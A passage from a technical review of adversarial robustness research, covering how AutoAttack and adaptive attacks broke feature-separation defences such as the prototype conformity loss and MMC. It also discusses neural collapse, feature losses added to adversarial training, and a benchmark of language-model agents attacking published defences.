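$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The largest probability for a wrong class is about $e^{-200}$, or roughly $10^{-87}$. Single-precision arithmetic has no positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability of every wrong class as 0 and that of the correct class as 1. Each term of the gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

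The ratio loss for the same logits is

$$\frac{-200 - 0}{0 - (-205)} = -\frac{200}{205} \approx -0.98$$

If the second logit rises by 1, the loss rises to −199/205, or about −0.971. The change is small, but the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one. The loss also concentrates on a single rival class. In this example, following its gradient mostly raises the second logit and lowers the third, and hardly changes the correct class's logit.

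Dividing all four logits by 100 leaves the ratio at −0.98 and the predictions unchanged. However, the probability of the correct class drops from 1 to 0.72, which changes the cross-entropy and makes its gradient usable again.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, also avoids the exponentials. However, it scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could still mask its gradient. In Croce and Hein's comparison, models kept up to 21 points more accuracy under attacks using the margin loss than under attacks using the ratio loss, and never more than 5 points less.

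AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio, which tries to raise the logit of a chosen class $t$ above that of the correct class:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

It runs this attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. The network trained with the prototype loss had 4.54% accuracy under five runs of the untargeted ratio attack and 1.13% under nine targeted runs.

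The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves the image towards it. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it still works when probabilities round to zero. The fourth attack is Square Attack, the gradient-free search over random patches, which makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

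An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This worst-case scoring gives a lower accuracy than any single attack when different attacks succeed on different images. FAB alone left the prototype-loss network with 0.71% accuracy, but the four attacks together left 0.28%, so the other three fooled the network on 43 of the 71 test images that had survived FAB.

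Using several attacks also guards against the failure of any one of them. For every model, Croce and Hein compared the accuracy left by each attack with that left by the most successful one. The largest gap on any model was 89 percentage points for APGD on the cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and no more than 12 for the targeted ratio attack.

### Two defences with almost no robustness left

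The table shows how the attacks performed on the two feature-separation networks and on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| | Prototype loss | MMC | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.16% | 93.52% | 87.14% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 32.32% | 31.4% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% | 89.48% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted ratio | 1.13% | 0.00% | 44.28% |
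| FAB | 0.71% | 0.00% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 35.82% | 53.10% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 0.28% | 0.00% | 44.04% |

AutoAttack lowered the estimated robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 3 points and that of the other two networks to almost zero. The network trained with the prototype loss classified only 28 of 10,000 images correctly under attack (0.28%), so it is about as vulnerable as an undefended one.

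Square Attack left both networks with slightly more than their reported accuracy, so on its own it would have seemed to confirm the developers' figures. Agreement between a white-box and a black-box attack is therefore weak evidence that either measures the true robustness. Pang and colleagues relied on such agreement when they compared PGD with SPSA.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and found lower accuracy than reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight, including both feature-separation networks.

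### Step length and objective

An appendix to the same paper helps separate the two failures. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five random starts, varying the step length and the loss.

| Network | Loss attacked | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss | Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Prototype loss | Ratio | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% |
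| MMC | Cross-entropy | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% |
| MMC | Ratio | 1.94% | 0.47% | 1.75% |
| Adversarial training | Cross-entropy | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Adversarial training | Ratio | 46.49% | 46.30% | 48.13% |

When attacking the prototype-loss defence, step length matters much more than the choice of the attack's objective. Cross-entropy works well if the steps are long. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ in their conference paper. Running 100 steps of that length from five starting points would have reduced accuracy to 17%, still almost four times the accuracy left by steps of $2\epsilon$.

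It is odd that such long steps work best, because a step of $2\epsilon$ sends each pixel value to one edge of its permitted range, whatever its current position. The attack therefore jumps between extreme perturbations and never explores the region between them. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. They suspect that defences vulnerable to it make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods. On the adversarially trained network, by contrast, the long steps did slightly worse than the short ones.

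This points to gradient masking, although Mustafa and colleagues had looked for it and concluded there was none. Their network has nonzero gradients, but these seem to change direction so quickly that an attack following them in small steps gets stuck. The 40-point gap between FGSM and PGD in Mustafa and colleagues' own results was an early sign of this.

Changing the step length does not help a cross-entropy attack on MMC, because the gradient has vanished for most images. Switching to the ratio loss brings accuracy below 2% at every step length. Pang and colleagues had avoided the vanishing gradient by attacking the MMC loss directly, and so measured an accuracy of 31.4% instead of almost 90%. But their untargeted attack did not move the features towards any wrong centre, so its gradient often pointed in an unhelpful direction.

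### Which prototype-loss network was tested

The network in Croce and Hein's evaluation matches none of the CIFAR-10 networks in the conference paper:

| Source | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, prototype loss | 90.45% | 27.2% |
| Conference paper, with FGSM examples | 91.28% | 42.5% |
| Conference paper, with PGD examples | 91.89% | 46.7% |
| Released code, prototype loss | 89.55% | 31.10% |
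| Tested by Croce and Hein | 89.16% | 32.32% (reported) |

Croce and Hein's appendix lists the model as a publicly available ResNet-110, but does not give the training variant or the source of the 32.32%. The closest match among the results documented with the released code is the variant trained with the prototype loss and no adversarial examples. Both of its figures are within about a point of the tested network's, while the two variants trained on adversarial examples differ by at least 10 points in robust accuracy.

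If this identification is right, the AutoAttack results refute the claim that the prototype loss provides robustness on its own, but they do not test the headline figure of 46.7%. The network behind that figure also trained on PGD examples, which could have given it some real robustness. There is still little reason to trust the figure, because Mustafa and colleagues measured it with the same ten-step attack that failed on the simpler network, and the PGD examples used in training may have been just as weak. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many defences that combine a new method with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples.

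### Aiming at the class centres

Tramèr and colleagues designed their attack on MMC by hand. They remark that most of the theory in the MMC paper is unrelated to the defence and that an evaluator can ignore it. An attacker needs to know only that the trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

They first looked at the logits and found them highly abnormal, with the largest typically near 0 and the others near −200. These values make sense if the logits are negative squared distances. The features of a correctly classified image lie close to their own centre and about 14.9 from the other centres, which gives a squared distance of about 222.

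Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, produced logits similar to MMC's, and attackers broke it by dividing the logits by a large constant. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MMC, accuracy dropped from 24% to 18%. They found this worrying because rescaling does not change any prediction and should not make an attack more successful. However, rescaling was clearly not enough to break the defence.

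The even spacing of the centres may explain why rescaling helped so little. When the features lie on the correct centre $\mu_y$, all nine wrong classes have the same probability $p$. The cross-entropy then pushes the features in the direction

$$p\sum_{i \neq y}(\mu_i - \mu_y) = p\,(-\mu_y - 9\mu_y) = -10\,p\,\mu_y$$

because the ten centres add up to zero. The attack therefore starts by moving straight away from the correct centre and favours no wrong class over the others. On this path the label cannot change until the features reach zero, at a distance of 10. The boundary with any single wrong class is only about 7.4 away. In practice, small differences between the classes would soon break the symmetry, but the attack begins badly.

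In their final attack, Tramèr and colleagues dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to one wrong centre:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

The attack targeted each wrong class in turn, and an image counted as broken if any attempt changed its label. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation had no adaptive attack and used PGD on the cross-entropy. This is not quite accurate, because Pang and colleagues' targeted attack also minimised the distance to a wrong class's centre. It left the 32-layer network with 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The main difference seems to be that it aimed at one wrong class per image rather than trying all nine. If nine attempts each failed independently on 26.6% of the images, fewer than one image in 100,000 would survive them all. Real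 attempts are not independent, since some images are harder to attack, but trying every class clearly makes a large difference.

The successful attack also shows that the network was steep enough for small perturbations to move features across the gap between the centres. If an image's features start on the correct centre, the attacker has to move them at least 7.4 to change the label, and did so without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031. The features therefore moved about 240 times as far as the most heavily changed pixel value.

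The feature-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues recommend succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 against another of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier that takes a VGG network's features as input. The attack on MMC uses the same idea but matches a class centre instead of another image's features.

### A parallel case: error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence also gives each class a fixed target vector and picks the one nearest to the output, but its targets are strings of bits. Each bit has its own classifier, trained to output 0 for some classes and 1 for the rest. Suppose four classes have the code words 000000, 111000, 000111 and 111111. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so if one classifier gets its bit wrong, the output is still closest to the correct code word, and an attacker has to flip more than one bit to change the prediction.

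Distance between code words protects well against independent errors, but an attacker can design one perturbation to fool several classifiers together. Like distance between class centres, it therefore does not guarantee robustness.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. The attack must have been failing at 0.5, because a budget that large lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. But Verma and Swami argued that the decline in accuracy towards zero as the budget grew was evidence against gradient masking.

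Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each classifier's output passed through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. Chains like this lose information to rounding. In single precision, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and its gradient becomes zero.

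The attack broke the defence in two stages. The first removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which lowered accuracy to below 20%. The second targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and accepted any perturbation that succeeded along the way, even if later steps undid it. This lowered accuracy to below 5%.

The network of Mustafa and colleagues had passed the same check, because its accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation budget was large enough, yet it had almost no robustness to AutoAttack at 8/255. Passing the check therefore shows only that the attack works at large budgets, although failing it is a strong sign of gradient masking.

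### What the developers replied

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper and offered to share code or adversarial examples. They report that the developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that the developers of the other, which they do not name, never replied. MMC and the error-correcting codes were both among the thirteen, so the developers of at least one of these two acknowledged that the attack worked.

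That study did not include the prototype conformity loss. The 2020 journal version of the paper by Mustafa and colleagues repeats the 46.7% figure and the claim that their defence does not suffer from gradient masking.

The attacks are hard to dispute, because anyone with the models can check that the adversarial examples fool them. The claims of about 30% robust accuracy are therefore wrong for the two networks that Croce and Hein tested.

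Tramèr and colleagues say they do not regard the techniques behind the thirteen defences as worthless, and that some versions may improve robustness. They ask for a strong adaptive evaluation before anyone claims this. Their caveat is fair because the attacks test particular trained networks, and a similar loss might work in a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant or alongside proper adversarial training. But the reported robustness was the main evidence that separating features protects a network by itself, and it did not hold up under a better attack.

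### Automating the attacks

AutoAttack revealed the failures of the prototype loss and MMC without any adjustment, so developers can now detect similar failures with a standard tool. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while AutoAttack as a whole reduced it to 18.50%. When they gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random starts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

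Adversarially trained models can also score too high, as the correction to the leading MeanSparse model showed. A second MeanSparse entry on RobustBench scores 72.08% under AutoAttack, but 68.94% under APGD when a smooth approximation replaces the part that disrupts the gradients. A human had to notice the problem and choose that approximation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

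Large language models offer another way to automate that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models could break defences without human help. An agent, which is a language model that can run code and revise its work, receives the paper describing a defence and the code implementing it, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. Scoring only requires checking whether the defended network misclassifies those images.

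The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 implementations from a self-study course, whose designers had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. Another model broke 54% of the course versions and 21% of the real ones.

The gap suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Lacking the right idea seems to have mattered less, since the agents' success rate did not improve significantly when Carlini and colleagues gave them the published paper that had already broken a defence. Some of those papers may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the rates would overstate how well the agents work independently.

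The 13% and 21% results come from early agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and AI companies have since released much stronger coding models, so these figures are not upper limits for current systems. Some of the benchmark's implementations are also simplified or use poor settings, so a successful attack on one does not prove that the defence itself fails.

Much of the published code no longer runs, a more basic obstacle that better agents would not remove. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of these to work after a few hours of effort on each, often because dependencies were outdated or instructions were missing. Only 46 papers made it into the benchmark.

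## Feature geometry measured in trained networks

Several groups have measured features directly, mostly in networks trained without a clustering loss, to study whether robust networks tend to have well-separated features. Breaking a defence cannot establish this, because it shows only that one trained network is not robust.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training produces tight, evenly spaced clusters by itself if it goes on for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and continued after the networks had fitted practically every training image. They called the pattern that emerged in the final features neural collapse. It has four parts:

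- The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the features, the class means become equally long, with the largest possible equal angles between them.
- The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

The class means form a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. For any number of classes, its angles are equal and match those of the fixed MMC centres.

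Training with cross-entropy alone therefore produces the arrangement of features that Pang and colleagues fixed in advance, yet ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under PGD attacks.

Papyan and colleagues nevertheless suggested that collapse makes networks more robust, because robustness improved as collapse progressed late in training. This is weak evidence that collapse caused the improvement, since the learning rate and training loss also fell during training and either could have affected robustness. A network that starts with almost no robustness can also improve and still be easy to fool.

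### What an attack does to the simplex

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined how adversarial attacks affect the simplex. They trained an 11-layer VGG network and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet for 400 epochs, long enough to fit all the training images. For the main CIFAR experiments, they then perturbed those images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured the features again.

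Their measure of tightness compares the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\right)$$

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of division. For a single feature, the measure is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and it goes to zero as each class collapses to a single point. Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't change it.

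Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the simplex in the ordinarily trained networks. PGD reduced their accuracy to zero, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the features formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex.

Su and colleagues grouped the same images by predicted class and found that the features pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of the wrong class, though their lengths varied. They call this cluster leaping. They confirmed it with a targeted attack that pushed each class towards the next one on the list. Every attack succeeded, and the attacked class means were again separated by equal angles but had unequal lengths.

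The conditions of this test favoured the clustering argument, because collapse is strongest on training images. Tight clusters didn't help because, as with MMC, the features changed so quickly with the input that a small perturbation was enough to move them across the gap between classes.

### Collapse after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks also showed neural collapse, on both clean and perturbed training images. The class means for clean and perturbed images formed the same simplex, but the perturbed features were spread more widely around it.

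This does not show that the simplex caused the robustness, because both could result from fitting the perturbed training images. Adversarial training drives the loss on those images towards zero, and collapse usually appears when a network fits its training data that closely.

TRADES minimises cross-entropy on clean images plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and perturbed images. In experiments by Su and colleagues, both terms approached zero, but the measures of collapse remained about ten times as high as after adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

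| Training | Clean training images | Attacked training images | Resists PGD on training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simplex | No simplex when grouped by true class | No |
| Adversarial | Simplex | Same simplex, wider clusters | Yes |
| TRADES | Much weaker collapse, no simplex | Much weaker collapse, no simplex | Yes |

Collapse on clean images is not sufficient for robustness, since the ordinary networks collapsed but were not robust. The TRADES networks became robust without forming a simplex. This is evidence against the view that clustering helps once training has also made the network less sensitive, although the adversarially trained networks are consistent with that view. In tests by Yang and colleagues, TRADES kept more accuracy under PGD than standard adversarial training did.

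Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require collapse. It still requires some separation, because a classifier can label images correctly only if the features of different classes lie on different sides of its boundaries.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that neural collapse on training images does not carry over to test images. In several of their settings, stronger collapse in training was associated with worse test performance.

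Su and colleagues found even less collapse on test images after robust training, and accuracy on attacked test images was below 40%. Near the end of adversarial training, this accuracy rose while the angles between the class means became less equal. If a regular simplex made the network more robust, we would expect accuracy to fall as the angles became less equal.

### Early layers

Su and colleagues also measured features at earlier layers of the ordinarily trained networks, where attacked CIFAR images formed clusters about as tight as those of clean images. The difference appeared only in later layers, which suggests that the network amplifies a perturbation as it passes through.

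Classifying attacked images by the nearest class mean at an early layer gave an accuracy of about 40%, although the full network misclassified all the attacked training images.

The 40% is accuracy against transferred examples only, because the attack was aimed at the full network. An attacker facing the early-layer classifier would follow that classifier's gradient instead, so the result is weaker support for supervising early layers than it may appear.

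### A correlation on point clouds

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about tidy features. It studies point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in three dimensions that an attacker can move, add to or delete. It compares models on ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of object, and reports that robustness "highly correlates with feature space quality".

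They measured this quality with the silhouette coefficient. For object $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance from its features to those of other objects in its class, and $b_i$ the average distance to those in the nearest other class. Its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

If $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 5$, the score is 0.6. The score is negative if the object is closer to another class than to its own. A model's coefficient is the average score over all objects.

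Huang and colleagues' defence replaces the classifier with a simplex that can rotate during training, and adds a loss that turns features towards their class mean and away from the nearest other class mean. With PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, it produced the best-separated features and an average accuracy of 78.8% under five attacks. The undefended network and the seven other defences scored between 25.3% and 47.9%, so the correlation between feature separation and accuracy under attack may depend heavily on this one model.

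That model also removes outlying points before classifying an object, so comparing it with the undefended network does not isolate the effect of feature geometry. Adding this filter alone to the undefended network raised its average from 39.5% to 45.6%, which is too small an increase to explain most of the gain.

The choice of attacks matters more. With DGCNN, another point-cloud network, the defence averaged 80.9% under the same five attacks but only 28.4% under a separate attack that preserves the object's shape. PointCutMix, a defence that mixes points from different objects during training, scored 41.9% under that attack. The attacks limit perturbations differently, so these figures don't measure robustness at a common budget, but they show that an average over five attacks can hide a serious weakness. Huang and colleagues report no attack adapted to their defence.

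The ablation gives mixed evidence about the clustering loss. Adding it to a fixed simplex classifier lowered PointNet's average accuracy under attack from 77.6% to 71.2%, but raised DGCNN's from 74.7% to 75.8%. With the rotating classifier, the loss raised the average for both networks.

### What a correlation can show

A correlation between feature separation and robustness across models can help predict which of several similar models is more robust, provided robustness was measured with strong enough attacks. It can't show that better separation would make a given model more robust, because models with different features usually also differ in their training data, loss or architecture. Adversarial training, for example, changes both the features and the network's sensitivity.

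Weak attacks can also create the correlation between tight clusters and robustness. In a plot of the MMC paper's results, tighter clusters would have appeared to make networks more robust, but the pattern would have disappeared under AutoAttack.

Separating features might even increase sensitivity. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that control simulated robots from images. Each agent uses a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. The agents share the same basic structure but learn their features with different losses. Dreamer-InfoNCE uses a contrastive loss that separates each example from the others in its batch, and Dreamer-Pro groups its features around prototypes.

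Dreamer-Pro was the least robust on both sets of tasks. R2-Dreamer, whose loss penalizes redundancy between features, was the most robust on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contrastive separation may make features change more steeply near the boundaries between examples. They suggest that prototypes may have a similar effect where an image's assignment switches between prototypes.

This would fit the Lipschitz argument, but Zhang and colleagues inferred it from the ranking of the agents and did not measure the gradients. Dreamer-Pro also had the lowest scores without an attack and did worst under random noise. On the robot-manipulation tasks, its average score under noise across perturbation sizes was 0.63, while the other agents scored at least 0.87. It may therefore rank low because it is a weaker agent in general. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their explanation does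 not mean that any one of these losses is universally more robust.

### Changing the geometry of robust networks

A better test of cause is to change the geometry while keeping the rest of the training the same. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, after comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

Removing the nonlinear parts of each network, such as its activation functions, left a single linear map from pixels to class scores. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the weight vectors of this map fell into two groups, animals and vehicles. The cosine between two vectors was close to 1 within a group and close to −1 across groups. The class means in the original, nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern, with related classes closer together.

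Equal spacing therefore does not occur in every robust network. Su and colleagues did find a simplex after adversarial training, but they trained for 400 epochs, until the networks had fitted every perturbed training image. Bai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and may have measured the features before collapse was complete.

The grouping also matched the errors under attack. Untargeted PGD often changed the prediction from one animal to another, but almost never from an animal to a vehicle or the reverse. All the pairs belong to the same network, so the distance between classes may affect which errors occur. But a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry, and this similarity could explain both the short distance and the successful attacks.

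Bai and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty that pulls together the outputs for classes in the same group. The table gives the results at 8/255 for an 18-layer network, both at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Attack | Adversarial training, best | With penalty, best | Adversarial training, last | With penalty, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.20% | 85.43% | 84.27% | 85.53% |
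| PGD, 20 steps | 50.12% | 52.54% | 46.50% | 47.78% |
| AutoAttack | 46.58% | 47.21% | 41.90% | 43.21% |

The 1.31-point gain under AutoAttack highlighted in the paper's text comes from the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, the gain is 2.4 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, or about 60 images out of 10,000. The table doesn't include variation between training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

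The penalty draws cats and dogs closer together without lowering robust accuracy, whereas MMC and the prototype loss push all classes apart. Greater distance between every pair of classes is therefore unlikely to be what makes adversarially trained networks robust.

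## Feature losses added to adversarial training

The guarantee for nearest-prototype classifiers grows with the distance between classes only if the network's sensitivity stays fixed, and ordinary training leaves that sensitivity high. Adversarial training lowers it, so wider gaps between classes might help an adversarially trained network. Several groups have tested this by adding a feature loss to adversarial training. Most of the gains under AutoAttack are below two points, and changing the training recipe can produce larger ones.

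### What a fair comparison needs

The accuracy of plain adversarial training varies between implementations. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a much smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, using later advice on settings such as weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, and reached 48.20%. A new loss trained with these later settings could therefore beat the older network by four points even if the loss itself added no robustness.

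The choice of checkpoint matters just as much. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 4.7 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best checkpoint and the end of training.

A fair test uses the same data, architecture, schedule and checkpoint rule for the baseline and the new method, changing only the feature loss. It evaluates both with AutoAttack and, because feature losses often change the logits, with an attack designed for the new loss. It also repeats the training to measure variation between runs. Xian and colleagues trained each method three times on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, and the standard deviations of accuracy under AutoAttack were 0.34 to 0.45 points, so two runs of the same method typically differ by about half a point. None of the papers discussed below meets all these conditions.

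The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026, which used 300 million extra synthetic images, kept about 25 points more accuracy than the 18-layer baseline. Larger networks help too. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) lists TRADES at 49.37% with an 18-layer network and 52.94% with a wide 34-layer one, on the same images.

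### Triplets built around an attacked image

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) began by plotting the final features of attacked CIFAR-10 images. In an undefended network, attacked deer images split into separate groups, one for each wrong class. Attacked truck images misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the bird cluster. After adversarial training, fewer attacks succeeded, but most of the misclassified trucks still lay among the birds.

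Their loss is meant to pull an attacked image back towards its own class and away from the class it is approaching. Each triplet takes three steps to build:

1. Attack a clean image with PGD on the cross-entropy. The result is the anchor.
2. Pick a random clean image of the same class as the positive example.
3. From a batch of clean images, pick the one from another class whose features are closest to the anchor's. This is the negative example.

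The distance between two feature vectors depends on the angle between them:

$$D(a, b) = 1 - \frac{|a^\top b|}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

and the triplet loss for an anchor $a$, positive $p$ and negative $n$ is

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\big(0,\ D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\big)$$

Suppose the cosine between anchor and positive is 0.8, the cosine between anchor and negative is 0.9, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.1. The attack has moved the image closer to the wrong class than to its own, and the loss is $0.2 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. If training lowers the cosine between anchor and negative to 0.6, the distance between them becomes 0.4 and the loss drops to zero.

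Training minimises the sum of the anchor's cross-entropy, a multiple of this loss and a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors. Mao and colleagues used the same wide network and hyperparameters as Mądry and colleagues. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version.

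| Training | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, clean image as anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| Triplet loss | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

The full method gained 4.8 points over adversarial training but lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy. Choosing the negative carefully seems to matter a great deal. With random negatives, the network appeared four points better than the baseline against PGD with one start, but almost all of that advantage disappeared with 20 starts.

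The gain was much smaller in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy against an attack with 20 starts rose by 1.2 points, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. With a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the gain under 20-step PGD was about half a point. The paper also claims up to 13.1 points more accuracy against types of attack not used in training, but that figure comes from DeepFool run for only two steps.

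Searching 1,000 candidates for a close negative, instead of using a single candidate, doubled the time each training step took, while robust accuracy under PGD varied by only 1.3 points across all the batch sizes tried. *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Bui, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons in a related loss, which contrasts each image with many positives and negatives at once. Its selection strategy keeps 42.8% of the positives and 6.3% of the negatives that the method would otherwise use. This makes the loss more efficient but does not show whether the loss adds robustness to adversarial training.

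Croce and Hein later attacked the triplet network with AutoAttack, along with a network that combined MMC with adversarial training.

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% |

The MMC network had the highest reported accuracy and the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. The reported figure was 11.5 points above the AutoAttack result, so adding adversarial training did not fix the evaluation problem. The low AutoAttack accuracy does not prove that MMC makes adversarial training worse, because the MMC paper used different architectures and training settings from those of Mądry and colleagues.

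The comparison between the first two rows is better controlled. Mao and colleagues' baseline has the same clean accuracy, 87.14%, as the network Croce and Hein tested, so it was probably the same published model. If so, the triplet loss kept an advantage of 3.4 points under a much stronger attack than the one its developers used. But the comparison covers only one trained network of each kind, so the gain may partly reflect other differences between the two training runs. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' plain 18-layer network, trained without a feature loss, has since scored slightly higher than the triplet network.

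Measurements of the features give little evidence that class separation explains the gains in robustness. Mao and colleagues divided the distance between misclassified attacked images and clean images of the class they were mistaken for by the average distance among those clean images. A larger ratio means better separation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ratio was 1.053 for adversarial training, 1.038 for logit pairing and 1.093 for the triplet loss. Logit pairing had the lowest ratio but was more accurate than adversarial training under PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet network's ratio was slightly lower than the baseline's, but its robust accuracy was slightly higher.

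### Hypersphere embedding

A second paper led by the first author of MMC separates classes by angle alone. An ordinary logit without its constant term is $w_j^\top f = \|w_j\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $j$. Hypersphere embedding, introduced as an addition to adversarial training by Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, rescales both vectors to length one, so that each logit is just the cosine. During training, it also subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by a scale $s$:

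$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the scale $s$ is 15 and the margin $m$ is 0.2. If an image has cosines of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.5 and 0.1 for two others, the scaled softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 without the margin and 0.82 with it. The margin raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.20, so training keeps widening the angular gap even after the model classifies the image correctly with high confidence.

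Pang and colleagues argue that this suits adversarial training because, without constant terms, the length of the features doesn't affect the predicted label but still affects the cross-entropy gradient. An attack therefore wastes part of each step on changing the length. They tested this on an ordinarily trained network, where two steps of PGD left 50.37% accuracy with the usual objective and 33.75% with normalised features. Using stronger attacks during training, with the same amount of computation, could produce a more robust network even if class separation contributed nothing.

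They trained wide 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without hypersphere embedding, on top of three versions of adversarial training. The table compares the gain under 20-step PGD with each network's lowest accuracy under any white-box attack in their tests, at a budget of 0.031.

| Base method | Gain under PGD | Lowest accuracy, base method | Lowest accuracy, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
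| Adversarial training | +5.4 points | 51.23% | 52.54% |
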